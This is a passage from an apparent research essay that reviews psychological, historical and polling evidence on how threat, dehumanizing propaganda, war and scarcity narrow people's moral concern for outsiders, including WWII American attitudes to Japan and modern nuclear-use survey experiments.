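These results fit the "luxury good" idea, but they don't show that beliefs matter independently of living conditions. Someone whose government reliably feeds and protects him may favour his cousins less because he needs them less, regardless of what he has heard about outsiders.

### Whether institutions can do the work

The philosopher Hanno Sauer claims a larger role for institutions. In *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle* (2019), he objects that if inclusive morality is a luxury, it is out of reach in the poor and violent places that need it most. Buchanan and Powell set out to refute conservatives who say human nature rules out much further moral progress, but Sauer thinks they have conceded the point everywhere it matters.

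Sauer suggests two solutions. One is to reduce disgust, which he thinks excludes people more than a lack of empathy does. Empathy is weak and hard to extend, but people can learn to be disgusted by almost anything, and can unlearn it. Many societies have lost much of their disgust at homosexuality and interracial marriage, and Sauer thinks growing empathy contributed little to this. He is probably right that disgust is this changeable, but propagandists can exploit that as easily as reformers can, so if anything his argument strengthens premise 2.

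The other way out is to stop relying on people's feelings. Millions of strangers cooperate to make a pen, though hardly any care about whoever will write with it, because the market gives each of them a selfish reason to do their part. Elections likewise force people who want power to pay some attention to the majority. Sauer argues that market cooperation doesn't depend on people becoming nicer. The ultimatum game results might suggest that markets work by making people nicer, but he considers this a welcome side effect.

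The argument about AI would be less worrying if institutions could protect outsiders even when private concern narrows, but that protection has limits. Markets protect only people who have something to trade and the freedom to trade it. They don't protect pigs, and Virginia's planters were selling tobacco across an ocean while their assembly removed one protection after another from slaves. Elections favor majorities, and although a constitution can do more for a minority, the amendments that guaranteed Black men's rights were still in force in 1904, when almost none of Louisiana's Black men could vote. Such institutions need people who will make sacrifices to enforce them, so Sauer's bypass depends on moral concern more than he suggests. It probably delays the harm, though, and a short wave of fear may pass before the institutions fail.

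### Pulls in both directions

In *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) propose that everyone feels both an inward pull, towards caring more for those close to them, and an outward pull, towards caring for everybody alike. Threat and scarcity strengthen the inward pull, but so do family attachment, group loyalty, a sense of duty and worries about contamination. Compassion, fairness and a dislike of drawing lines between people strengthen the outward pull.

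Favoritism toward people like oneself and concern for others both appear very early in life. Ten-month-old babies prefer to take a toy from somebody who speaks their own language, and babies of about nine to twelve months prefer characters who harm others unlike the babies. But one-year-olds will also help an unrelated adult who can't reach something, without being rewarded. By about 15 months, babies look longer at an unequal division than at an equal one, which researchers take as a sign that they expected fairness.

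If Graham and colleagues are right, perceived threat is only one of several ways to narrow a moral circle. Somebody could narrow it without frightening anyone by appealing to duty, as JD Vance did with the order of love. Or the outward pull could weaken by itself, which may be what happened to the northern voters. Premise 2 is then better supported, because it doesn't depend on fear alone. But the theory has two opposing forces and a long list of causes for each, so it predicts very little unless somebody can measure the forces separately.

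### What children think

Marshall and colleagues collect evidence that children's circles of moral concern start wide and narrow with age. In all five countries of the study described earlier, children began with the view that strangers must help one another. Conservatives who believe that evolution made people tribal might expect the opposite, that children start with narrow circles and widen them as they learn to reason.

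Distance and species show a similar pattern. In one study, American children aged five to nine heard about an adult who needed help and a bystander who was either close by or far away. Younger children were more likely than older ones to say the bystander had to help, wherever he was. The younger children talked about how bad the situation was ("She might have broken her leg"), while older children tended to say that "everyone gets to choose what they want to do". In another study, American children of the same ages tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over one person. Adults chose the person even over a hundred of either animal.

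Children therefore don't seem to simply start out with narrow concern, although babies' preference for their own language makes it hard to say they start out with broad concern either. Perceived threat doesn't easily explain the change, since nothing in these stories was frightening. Marshall and colleagues suggest that children absorb local values such as individualism, come to understand that helping means giving something up, and learn what kinship and distance mean. The first explanation supports premise 2, because it means children's concern depends partly on what the people around them say.

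The differences between countries are also not what we would expect if moral concern were a luxury good. Older children in Germany and the United States, which are rich and safe, recognized fewer duties to strangers than those in Uganda, which is much poorer. Perhaps people who can't count on the state have more need for a rule that bystanders must help. But the children were judging duties to strangers, and they might have answered differently about a hostile tribe or a disliked minority.

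All of these studies record what children say somebody ought to do. How children act is less clear. In some experiments they favour family and friends more as they get older, and in others they become readier to give their own stickers to a stranger. Young children may also readily say that everyone must help because they don't yet appreciate what helpers have to give up, in which case their concern would look less broad if they had to give something up themselves.

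## Dehumanization and whether it causes harm

Dehumanization means seeing or describing people as less than fully human. A ten-year-old can think bystanders may walk past an injured stranger without dehumanizing the stranger. Many scholars think dehumanization helps people commit atrocities. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to lice, and before the Rwandan genocide of 1994 Hutu propaganda compared Tutsis to snakes and cockroaches. If such language makes an audience more willing to harm the people described, it is good evidence for premise 2. But propagandists might also use it because they and their audience already hate those people, or because they need an excuse for what they have done.

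### Forms and measures

The psychologist Nick Haslam asked people which traits set humans apart from other species and, separately, which traits are characteristic of humans. People answered the first question with traits such as rationality, refinement and civility, and the second with warmth, openness and emotional depth. Haslam concluded that people dehumanize others in two ways. In the animalistic form, they think others lack the first set of traits, and see them as coarse, childlike and out of control. A planter who calls his slaves brutes is dehumanizing them in this way. In the mechanistic form, people think others lack the second set, and see them as cold, rigid and passive, like machines. A manager who thinks of his workers as units of labour is doing this. According to *Apology and Its Acceptance*, researchers have found traces of both forms even in how people see artists and businesspeople.

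Other psychologists have looked for different qualities that dehumanizers deny to others. Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues proposed that people readily grant outsiders anger and fear, which animals also have, but are slower to grant them pride, guilt or remorse, a pattern they called infrahumanization. Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske studied whether people think about others' minds at all. Brain regions involved in thinking about other people's thoughts were less active when participants saw pictures of homeless people and drug addicts than when they saw members of their own group.

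Most of these forms are subtle. Someone who gives immigrants a slightly lower score for nostalgia probably doesn't know that a researcher will read this as a judgement of how human immigrants are. Dehumanization is blatant when any ordinary observer would recognise it. Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced the usual measure of blatant dehumanization in *The ascent of man* (2015). They showed people the popular image of human evolution, with five silhouettes progressing from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and asked them to place various groups along it on a scale from 0 to 100. American participants put Americans and Europeans at about 92 on average, Arabs at about 81 and Muslims at about 78. Participants who rated Arabs as less evolved tended to be more supportive of discriminating against them.

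Respondents give much lower scores to people they see as enemies or criminals. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) asked 396 Americans to rate Islamic terrorists, paedophiles and the Russian soldiers who had invaded Ukraine, and 55% of respondents scored at least one of these groups at 70 or below.

### Whether it is more than dislike

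Most people dislike paedophiles, so giving them a low humanness score might just be a dramatic way of expressing hatred. In principle, dehumanization and dislike can occur separately. Some European colonists may have felt warmly towards indigenous people while believing that those people lacked a rational soul, and respondents in some countries have rated high-status foreigners as at least as human as themselves while liking them less.

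Moral condemnation is also distinct from dehumanization, though related to it. In three studies of attitudes to criminals, *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that dehumanization correlated with anger, disgust and contempt at between .21 and .37. Those three emotions correlated more strongly with one another, at .49 to .80. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* (2025) found that people placed wrongdoers lower on the evolution slider the more their behaviour harmed others or degraded the body. Disloyalty made no clear difference to where people placed wrongdoers, although people did think it was wrong.

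Landry and colleagues combined 88 papers and data sets covering 128,022 people to test whether dehumanization predicts support for violence beyond what dislike predicts. Support for violence correlated at .35 with dehumanization and at .16 with dislike. In a statistical model that included both, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike no longer did.

That comparison relied on somewhat weak measures of dislike. Most were simple ratings of how warm or cold people felt towards a group, which correlated with support for violence at only .09. Measures of prejudice, such as homophobia, correlated at .33, about as strongly as dehumanization. Landry and colleagues therefore ran seven new surveys in four conflicts and measured hatred, contempt, disgust and anger, along with beliefs that the other group was immoral or stupid. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme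 violence in all seven. When the samples were combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher on dehumanization but the same on dislike scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on support for violence.

This is fairly strong evidence, but it may not settle the matter. Someone who has already chosen 7, the maximum, for hatred can only report hating a group even more by dragging the evolution slider further down. Landry and colleagues also asked 1,180 people who had scored a group at 70 or below what they meant, and 59% said they meant it literally. However, the literal option was that "in some sense, you believe they are truly less than human", and "in some sense" could include a metaphorical sense.

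### Experiments on willingness to harm

Surveys can't show what dehumanization causes. Albert Bandura and two colleagues attempted a direct test in 1975. They asked students to supervise a group of decision-makers and to punish poor decisions with electric shocks at any of ten strengths. The decision-makers didn't exist, so nobody was hurt. Beforehand, some students overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, some overheard it described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch", and others heard no description. Students chose shocks more than twice as strong for the "animalistic" group as for the praised group, with shocks for the undescribed group in between.

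As Landry and colleagues point out, the description included the word "rotten", so it presumably made students dislike the group as well as think it less human, and either could explain the stronger shocks.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tried to study dehumanization without relying on insults. They defined it as failing to recognise another person's mind, including the ability to make plans, feel pain, love and hate. They also argued that it should matter for only some kinds of violence. Someone who hurts a person for money would rather not think about what the victim feels, but someone taking revenge wants the victim to suffer and to understand why, so he has to see the victim as having a mind.

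Their surveys fit this idea. Among 187 Americans, those who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −.39). Perceived humanity was unrelated to approval of executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers. A second survey asked only about drone strikes and varied the victims. People who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that killed them, but people who saw less humanity in terrorists were no more willing to accept strikes against terrorists.

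Three experiments followed, each with about 350 to 360 participants. In one, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he lured poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. In the other two, participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for being evil, or imagined no harm. They then rated the stranger's mind.

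| What participants rated | Comparison | When the motive was money | When the motive was punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to break his thumb (1–7) | "A man" / John | 4.64 / 3.90 | 4.04 / 4.13 |
| Humanity of a stranger who is awake (1–5) | Harm imagined / no harm | 3.91 / 4.46 | 3.98 / 3.78 |
| Humanity of a stranger who is asleep (1–5) | Harm imagined / no harm | 2.99 / 2.85 | 3.60 / 2.98 |

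Participants were more willing to hurt the anonymous man than John for money, but not as punishment. They also saw the waking stranger as less human after imagining that they had hurt him for $10. Ratings of the sleeping stranger started low, since people attribute less of a mind to unconscious people, but rose among participants who imagined punishing him. Rai and colleagues suggest that punishment seems pointless unless the victim can understand it.

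The thumb experiment is the only one of the three that tests whether dehumanization increases willingness to harm, and its evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. If motive made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large between the money and punishment results about one time in twelve. The experiment also dehumanized the man only by saying very little about him, leaving out details such as his hair colour. That is quite different from calling a group vermin, and people may simply be kinder to someone with a name and a personality.

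The results also seem to conflict with later evidence. In Landry and colleagues' combined data, dehumanization was most closely linked to support for violence when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral norms, the kinds of victims for whom Rai and colleagues found no link. Landry and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to different definitions of dehumanization. This is plausible, because someone can believe that a terrorist makes plans and feels pain and still consider him lower than a human being.

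Rai and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that comparing Jews to rats in Nazi Germany did less to increase officials' hatred than to reduce the wider public's sympathy. This would fit the widespread indifference that Ian Kershaw described.

The most direct recent experiment tried to reduce dehumanization, partly because encouraging it would be hard to justify. Landry and colleagues recruited 753 Americans and showed some of them an article and video testimony in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt about invading Ukraine or described refusing orders. The rest saw nothing. Those who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers about half a standard deviation less. Their support for Ukrainian war crimes against Russian soldiers, such as executing prisoners, was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale.

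So a short message changed how much protection people thought enemy soldiers deserved, which is what premise 2 requires. It is less clear why the message worked. The soldiers' remorse also reduced every kind of dislike the researchers measured. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the fall in dehumanization accounts for most of the effect, but they measured all these attitudes in one sitting and can't rule out that support for war crimes fell first, or that something unmeasured changed both.

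### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

Experiments can't study genocide directly, so *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) uses historical evidence. The researchers extracted 57,011 words that referred to Jews from English translations of 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. A program then counted words for two kinds of mental state. "Experience" words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" concern feeling, while "agency" words such as "plan" and "think" concern reasoning and intention. If propagandists prepared Germans for murder by denying that Jews had feelings, experience words should have become rarer before July 1941, which the researchers treat as the start of the Holocaust.

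Experience words did become rarer. They became more common over those years in the same propaganda's passages about other subjects, so the decline wasn't a general change in Nazi prose. Negative emotion words showed no trend, which suggests the propaganda wasn't simply growing more hostile.

After the killing began, agency words about Jews increased, especially words about scheming and evil. Landry, Orr and Mere speculate that propagandists were now portraying Jews as demons, clever but morally subhuman, perhaps to reassure the many executioners traumatised by the shootings. But agency words increased by almost exactly the same amount in passages that weren't about Jews. The two sets of passages diverged only afterwards, and the change in trend for the passages about Jews was not quite statistically significant. These results are therefore weak evidence for the demonization theory, though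 it may be right.

The earlier decline is also uncertain. The archive had too little text for 81% of the months before July 1941, and only one person selected the passages. A word count treats "the Jews are full of hatred" as attributing an emotion to Jews, though no reader would take it as humanizing. Even a perfect count would show only what the Nazis printed before the genocide, not whether it made anyone more willing to kill.

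### Harriet Over's challenges

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanization explains much. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), she argues that scholars have collected examples of propagandists comparing victims to animals and overlooked everything that doesn't fit. People also compare their own side to animals. Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag, and the English called a king Lionheart.

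Propagandists also accuse their victims of things that only humans can do. In a 1939 Nazi text, Hermann Esser called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Over draws on the philosopher Kate Manne, who points out that torturers humiliate their victims and force them to watch others die, which would make no sense if the torturers saw their victims as rats. Over argues that in such cases people attack their victims because they believe the victims have human malice and cunning.

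She thinks the usual trait lists hide this because they are too flattering to humanity. If Haslam had asked how humans differ from angels instead of other species, people might have answered greed, jealousy and spite. On a list with those traits, people could rate a hated minority as more human than the majority. Seeming less than human also doesn't always put someone in danger. For example, parents adore their babies, who lack refinement and rationality.

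Over's own explanation is that animal names are efficient insults. Calling a group lice conveys at once that its members are dirty, threatening, low in status and all the same. The listener doesn't have to believe that they are less than human.

In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) replied that Over had attacked a straw man. They say that psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree, and have never claimed that it always leads to harm or that every animal comparison is degrading. They left spite and disloyalty off their lists on purpose, because including them would have confused dehumanization with dislike. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) also think that most of her challenges target an exaggerated version of the theory, but they welcome her suggestions for research.

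The philosopher David Livingstone Smith defends a bolder claim, that dehumanizers conceive of people as subhuman creatures. He now thinks they see their victims as human and subhuman at once, which is why they find them monstrous. This could explain why killers call their victims vermin but also accuse them of treason. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over asks what evidence could count against Smith's view, and notes that cartoon animals are also part human but don't horrify anyone. She also proposes a fairer test of the historical claim, in which researchers would commit to a method in advance and then count how often Nazi texts and Rwandan radio broadcasts described victims as human and as subhuman.

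Over is more persuasive about the subtle forms than the blatant ones. Guilt, for example, is unpleasant to feel but makes a person nicer to deal with, so someone who thinks foreigners feel less guilt may just think they are worse people rather than less human. Experiments from her own research group support this reading, as reported in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024). Even *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026), which defends the concept, accepts that trait lists can mislead, since adults credit children with fewer of the listed traits for reasons unrelated to their humanity. Recent work on children's attitudes to classmates who don't conform to gender norms has produced conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization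 in Children* (2025) reports that children dehumanize such classmates, but *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) found no subtle dehumanization in a similar setting.

Ratings on the evolution slider are harder to explain away, because they predict support for killing even among people who report equal hatred. Over's account of language may still be right, though. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) conclude that animal slurs make people more willing to harm a group by making its members seem unpleasant. For the argument about AI, this effect matters more than its mechanism.

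### When the harm comes first

People may dehumanize someone they have hurt afterwards to feel better about it. The sociologist Aliza Luft, who studied the Rwandan genocide, argues that dehumanizing language can emerge during the killing, where it helps killers cope with guilt and signals to everyone else that the violence is normal. The drop in ratings among participants who imagined pricking a stranger for $10 is consistent with this explanation.

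Two older sets of experiments seemed to show the same thing for whole groups. In one, participants who read that humans had killed large numbers of aliens attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the aliens. In the other, Serbian participants did the same to Bosnian Muslims after being reminded of Serbian responsibility for genocide. But in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) point out that several key statistical tests in that research failed, one of them badly.

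They ran three new studies with British participants. In the first, 252 people read about residents of Lagos, Nigeria. Some read that climate change was harming Lagos and that British people shared the blame, some read that oil companies were to blame, and some read nothing about harm. The first group felt more responsible but credited the residents with as many uniquely human emotions as the second group did. A study of exploited workers in the fashion industry and a more sensitive version of the Lagos study gave the same result.

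These studies make it less likely that guilt regularly leads to subtle dehumanization. They provide little evidence about Luft's killers, who had far more to justify than a British car owner. They also didn't test for blatant dehumanization.

Conflict could also produce both the dehumanization and the harm. People at war have reasons to hate and fear the other side, and they might call their enemies animals and support killing them even if neither causes the other. *Ameliorating War's Shadows* offers some evidence that conflict produces dehumanization. Participants with more disturbing memories of war dehumanized the other side more. Participants also dehumanized the other side more when researchers led them to believe that it dehumanized them. Their average score was 5.56, compared with 3.30 among those led to believe the opposite.

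The experiment with the remorseful Russian soldiers suggests that changing what people think of the enemy can reduce their support for violence even while a war continues, so conflict alone doesn't explain that support. The war was the same for both groups of Americans, but the group that saw the soldiers' testimony became less willing to endorse war crimes. The testimony may also have made the soldiers seem less threatening, but that would be a change in belief too.

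### Cause, sign or justification

Dehumanizing language probably causes moral concern to contract, although it may work mostly by making people seem disgusting or dangerous and only partly by making them seem less human. Bandura's students gave harsher shocks after a few hostile words, and Americans favored more protection for enemy prisoners after a few minutes of humane testimony. Both results support premise 2, but they give little support to premise 4, because the researchers measured the effects almost immediately and participants gave up nothing by giving imaginary shocks or stating opinions about a foreign war.

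Dehumanizing language is also a useful sign that concern has narrowed, since people who dehumanize a group are more likely to support violence against it. But calling people "criminals" or "traitors" can have much the same effect, and a program that searched only for words like "vermin" would miss those words. Concern can also shrink with almost nothing said, as it did when northern voters lost interest in the rights of Black southerners. Dehumanization as a justification has the weakest laboratory support of the three, but it is plausible that people who have killed use it this way.

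Evidence about how easily humane messages could undo the damage is relevant to premise 5. Over warns that asking people to reflect on an outgroup's humanity could backfire if they start thinking about its supposed malice. The Russian soldiers may have won sympathy specifically because they showed remorse, an admirable human quality. Landry and colleagues also had to pay people to watch the soldiers on video, and they doubt that anyone who firmly believes an enemy is subhuman would watch such a video unpaid.

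## What war does to concern for outsiders

If perceived threat narrows concern, war should narrow it faster than almost anything else, since the enemy really is trying to kill people and governments have good reason to keep saying so. The war between the United States and Japan is a good case because pollsters asked Americans about the Japanese throughout the fighting and for some time afterwards.

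### From condemning bombing to accepting it

When Japan bombed Chinese cities in 1937, the US State Department called such attacks "contrary to principles of law and of humanity". In 1939 President Roosevelt begged every country at war to refrain from them. In *War Without Mercy*, a history of racism in the Pacific war, Dower (1986) contrasts these statements with what the United States did later. American forces firebombed Tokyo with 334 aircraft on the night of 9 March 1945, killing between 80,000 and 100,000 people and leaving more than a million homeless. By the time Japan surrendered in August, American bombing had killed about 400,000 Japanese civilians.

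Dower found hardly any public protest against the raids, although one of General MacArthur's aides privately called them "ruthless and barbaric". In a poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Stanford News, 2017).

Polls on poison gas show how fast such norms can weaken. The National WWII Museum reports that the share of Americans who disapproved of using gas fell from 75% in September 1944 to 65% in March 1945 and 54% in June, after the battle of Okinawa. The United States did not use gas in the war.

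The Allies burned German cities too, so contempt for the Japanese can't fully explain the acceptance of bombing. Americans had condemned the bombing of civilians within living memory, but by 1945 very few would defend the norm against it.

### Polls on killing the Japanese

The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) collected wartime polls on Japan in a 1946 report. In February 1944 it had asked people, if they had their say, "how would we treat the people who live in Japan after this war". Of those asked, 40% chose lenient treatment, 49% strict supervision and 20% severe punishment, with some giving more than one answer. About half of those who chose severe punishment, or a tenth of everyone asked, wanted to annihilate the Japanese. One respondent wanted to get rid of "every last one, women and children, too".

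In November 1944 (December, according to Dower), Gallup asked what "we should do with Japan as a country after the war". 13% wanted to kill all surviving Japanese, and another 33% wanted to destroy Japan as a state or break it up. Only 8% emphasized rehabilitation. The 13% is more striking because respondents seem to have answered in their own words, without the pollster suggesting extermination.

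The British ambassador in Washington wrote that exterminationist feeling was "universal", and Dower suspects that the polls understated it. But the ambassador was probably generalising from officials and newspapers. In one poll, two in five Americans favoured leniency and one in ten favoured annihilation.

Dower attributes much of the hatred to racism that existed long before Pearl Harbor. Americans were less harsh towards their white enemies. In NORC's February 1944 survey, only 8% wanted severe treatment for the Germans. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Dower's book leaves the impression that racism was a primary cause of the war. Other historians give more weight to how the two armies fought. The dispute matters here because, if Dower is right, the war partly revealed how little concern Americans already had for the Japanese. There is some evidence for this. In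 1937, 43% of Americans sympathised with China in its war against Japan and 2% with Japan, according to Gallup figures in the Los Angeles Times' *On Japan and the Japanese*. But people can sympathise with an invaded country without wanting to exterminate the invaders.

### How quickly the hatred faded

American opinion began to soften within weeks of the surrender. The table uses NORC's figures, and the first row leaves out people with no opinion.

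| View | During the war | After the surrender |
|---|---|---|
| The Japanese people will always want to go to war | 56% (July 1945) | 37% (May 1946) |
| The Japanese people share the blame for wartime cruelties | 57% (July 1945) | 44% (September 1945) |
| If the Japanese are starving, the US should sell them food | 34% (1943) | 46% (1946) |
| If they are starving and can't pay, the US should give them food | 30% (1943) | 30% (1946) |

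Americans became more willing to sell food to starving Japanese people but no more willing to give it away, so opinion recovered faster than the willingness to sacrifice. Before the surrender, 65% opposed the United States helping to rebuild Japan's peacetime industries, while 73% said yes afterward when asked only whether it should allow the Japanese to rebuild them. NORC reported this as a dramatic reversal, but much of it may come from the change in wording.

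Dower's simplest explanation for the recovery is that the stereotypes were wrong. The Japanese turned out to be tired of war and glad to have peace. He also argues that the old images survived in a friendlier form. In September 1945 the cover of a US Marine magazine showed a smiling marine with an annoyed monkey in a Japanese uniform on his shoulder. Writers who had diagnosed the Japanese as childish now praised them as good pupils. Americans could therefore become kinder to the Japanese without accepting them as equals.

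Buchanan and Powell would predict roughly this, since a defeated and occupied Japan was no longer a threat. The law changed more slowly. Japanese immigrants could not become US citizens until 1952, and Congress did not apologise for the wartime internment of Japanese Americans until 1988.

### Trading foreign civilians for soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether Americans would make a similar choice today. Participants read a mock news article in which Iran responds to US sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier. The attack kills 2,403 people, the same number who died at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The United States can then fight a ground war in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

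About 60% of participants approved of a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that approval was almost as high when the bomb would kill 2 million. Support was a little weaker when participants said which option they would prefer, rather than whether they would approve of the president's decision, and just under half preferred the bomb that would kill 2 million.

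*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments with the same scenario, on 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. The number of soldiers at risk varied, and the article told participants that the United States would win the ground war anyway. Support for killing 100,000 Iranians was 13.8% when the article didn't mention troop deaths and 50% when it projected 40,000 of them. Support for killing 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Even when 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth of participants preferred the bomb, which in the 2 million version meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

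Support for bombing also depended on the options available. Participants who had first considered only the bomb that would kill 2 million later got a third option, a bomb that would kill 100,000. Support for using one bomb or the other rose from 27.6% to 40%. One participant described the less deadly option as "kind of like a bargain".

When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery ran a version of the original study with conventional bombs, support for such choices fell among people they prompted to think about the laws of war.

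These experiments show that many Americans give foreign civilians little weight, but not necessarily that this weight falls. Someone who always values one American soldier as much as five Iranian civilians would refuse to kill 100,000 Iranians to save 8,000 soldiers but agree to do it to save 40,000, even though her concern for Iranians hasn't changed. Many participants weren't calculating even this carefully, since support for the two bombs was similar until the number of soldiers at risk reached 8,000. The participants also weren't at war with Iran and had no say in whether a bomb was dropped.

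### Gaza and Ukraine

During the 2014 war in Gaza, the psychologists Emile Bruneau and Nour Kteily had about 500 Israelis and 350 Palestinians rate each other's group on the evolution slider. The two sides dehumanized each other to a similar and extreme degree, although Israel was far more powerful. On both sides, people who dehumanized the enemy more were also more hostile, even after the researchers allowed for dislike. But the researchers surveyed people only during the war, so we can't tell how much of the dehumanization existed before it.

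In July 2025, nearly two years into the war in Gaza, the Israel Democracy Institute asked Israelis how much reports of famine and suffering there troubled them. Among Jewish Israelis, 79% said not much or not at all, while 86% of Arab citizens of Israel said they were troubled. Some Jewish respondents may not have believed the reports, which their government disputed, but people can be troubled by reports they aren't sure are true.

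Disbelief was also common among Palestinians. In late 2023 the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research found that 72% thought Hamas had been right to attack Israel on 7 October, while fewer than one in ten thought Hamas had committed the atrocities against civilians shown in videos of the attack. This approval means that concern for Israeli civilians did little to restrain support, but it doesn't directly measure indifference to them, because someone who denies that the killings happened may still think that killing families in their homes is wrong.

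In early February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 34% of Ukrainians had a good opinion of Russia. In May, 2% did. The pollsters could no longer reach everyone, since millions had fled or were living under occupation, but this can hardly explain such a large fall. However, the poll measured opinion of the country rather than its people, and someone can detest a government that is shelling their town and still pity its conscripts.

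### Generosity inside the boundary

Ukrainians became more generous to one another at the same time. After the invasion, Ukraine rose from tenth place to second in the World Giving Index, which combines donating money, volunteering and helping strangers.

Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016) and found that people exposed to wartime violence tended to cooperate more afterwards, for example by joining community groups or sharing more in experimental games. The effect was modest on average but often lasted for years. In an earlier study, Bauer and other colleagues asked children in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Those more affected by war were more egalitarian towards people from their own school or village, but not towards people from elsewhere.

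The outsiders in that study were pupils from another school or people from a distant village, not enemies. War seems to have taught people to look after those they depended on, without making them hostile to everyone else. Some survivors even become kinder to outsiders. When refugees from Ivory Coast fled to Liberia in 2010 and 2011, Liberians who had suffered violence in their own civil war took in more of them and showed less bias against refugees from other ethnic groups (Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse, *Violence, Empathy and Altruism*).

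American polls suggest that people can care more about soldiers and neighbours without caring less about foreigners. In March 1946, 68% of Americans told NORC they would accept meat and butter rationing again to feed needy countries that had fought on their side. Of these people, 36% also wanted to give free food to Japan, a former enemy, compared with 19% of those who refused rationing.

Solidarity narrows concern more directly when protecting one's own side means harming the other. In the 2024 experiments, women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the article projected American deaths, and less willing when it didn't mention any. The researchers think women cared more about saving the troops. Solidarity can also make sympathy for the enemy look like betrayal. Dower writes that the few people who objected to the bombing of German cities were usually dismissed as idealists,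 fools or traitors. This gave anyone who privately shared their doubts a good reason to keep quiet.

### Guilt, necessity and danger

Much of the apparent loss of concern in wartime could be a change in factual beliefs. Americans who wanted to crush Japan completely argued that the Japanese would fight to the last man anyway, that a half-beaten Japan would rearm as Germany had after 1918, and that only devastation would cure the Japanese of militarism. Someone who believed all this could support firebombing and still care about the children it killed. The fall in opposition to poison gas may also reflect a belief that gas would end the war sooner.

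Better evidence of narrowed concern comes from cases where people favored cruelty that would gain nothing, and so weren't choosing the lesser evil. In 1943, 31% of Americans said the United States should send the Japanese no food if they were starving after the war, even if they could pay for it. In December 1945, 22.7% told *Fortune* magazine they wished their country had used many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender.

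Beliefs about guilt are harder to classify. In June 1945, 63% of Americans thought the Japanese people entirely approved of killing and starving prisoners, and 31% thought the same of the Germans. If people give less weight to someone's suffering because they think he deserves it, their concern for him has contracted, whether or not they are right, though no belief about guilt can justify starving a baby.

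Danger is different because, in Buchanan and Powell's theory, a belief in danger causes concern to narrow. The war therefore supports the theory and is another strong case for premise 1. It is weaker support for premise 2, because the frightening messages Americans heard were about an enemy that really had attacked them. About 27% of American and British prisoners died in Japanese captivity, compared with 4% in German and Italian captivity.

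Still, Americans thought the Japanese crueller than the Germans, even though at least 3.5 million Soviet prisoners had died in German captivity by mid-1944. Dower attributes this partly to publicity. The US and British governments held back news of Japanese atrocities against white prisoners for months, then released it at chosen moments. On the other side, the Japanese military told civilians on the island of Saipan that Americans would torture and exterminate them. Several thousand killed themselves rather than be captured, according to The National WWII Museum's *There Are No Civilians in Japan*.

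The most useful comparison for premise 2 comes from an army survey, published in July 1944, that NORC reprinted. It found that 42% of infantrymen who had fought the Japanese in the Pacific wanted to wipe out the whole Japanese nation, compared with a majority of infantrymen in Europe, who had never fought them. The men who had faced the danger themselves were less likely to want extermination than those who had mostly heard about it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

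## What scarcity does to concern for outsiders

A bad harvest, unlike an invasion, is usually nobody's fault, so it can show whether hardship narrows concern when there is no enemy to fear. Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that hardship will narrow concern even then. Whether people respond to the shortage itself or to their beliefs about it also matters for premise 2.

Scarcity can be real, when people have less than they need, or only felt, when they believe there isn't enough or soon won't be. Inequality is different from scarcity, since equally poor farmers can all starve, and a rich city can have enormous gaps in wealth without anyone going hungry.

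A fall in giving is hard to interpret when people have less to give. Violence is better evidence, because people don't need resources to refrain from killing a stranger. It's still imperfect, since hunger makes robbery more tempting. Several researchers have studied whether people attack minorities and other vulnerable people more often in hard times.

### Cold summers and attacks on Jews

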